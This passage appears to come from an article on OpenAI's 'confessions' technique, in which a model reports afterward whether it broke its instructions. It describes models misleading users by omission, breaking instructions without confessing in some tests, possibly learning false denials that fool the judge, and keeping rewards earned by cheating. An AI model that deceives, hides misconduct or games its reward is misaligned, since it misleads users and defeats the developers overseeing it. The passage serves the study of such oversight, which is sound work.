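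The format also makes it harder to mislead by omission. The agent that estimated March's sales can otherwise mislead by not mentioning the estimate. In a confession, it has to list the instruction to update every month and say whether it followed it. To hide the estimate, it must either make a false statement or leave out an instruction that the judge may know about.

Across tests that OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all answers, so if the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to about one bad answer in five. OpenAI attributes most of these failures to confusion rather than deceit, since a model can't confess to a mistake it hasn't detected. The experiments were small, so they don't show whether longer training would lead a model to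 write false denials that the judge accepts.

Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer honestly about everything the confession covers and still not reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about. Confessions don't deter the original misconduct, because the model keeps any reward it earned by cheating. A user who reads only the main answer is still misled unless the developer or another program reads the confession and acts on it.
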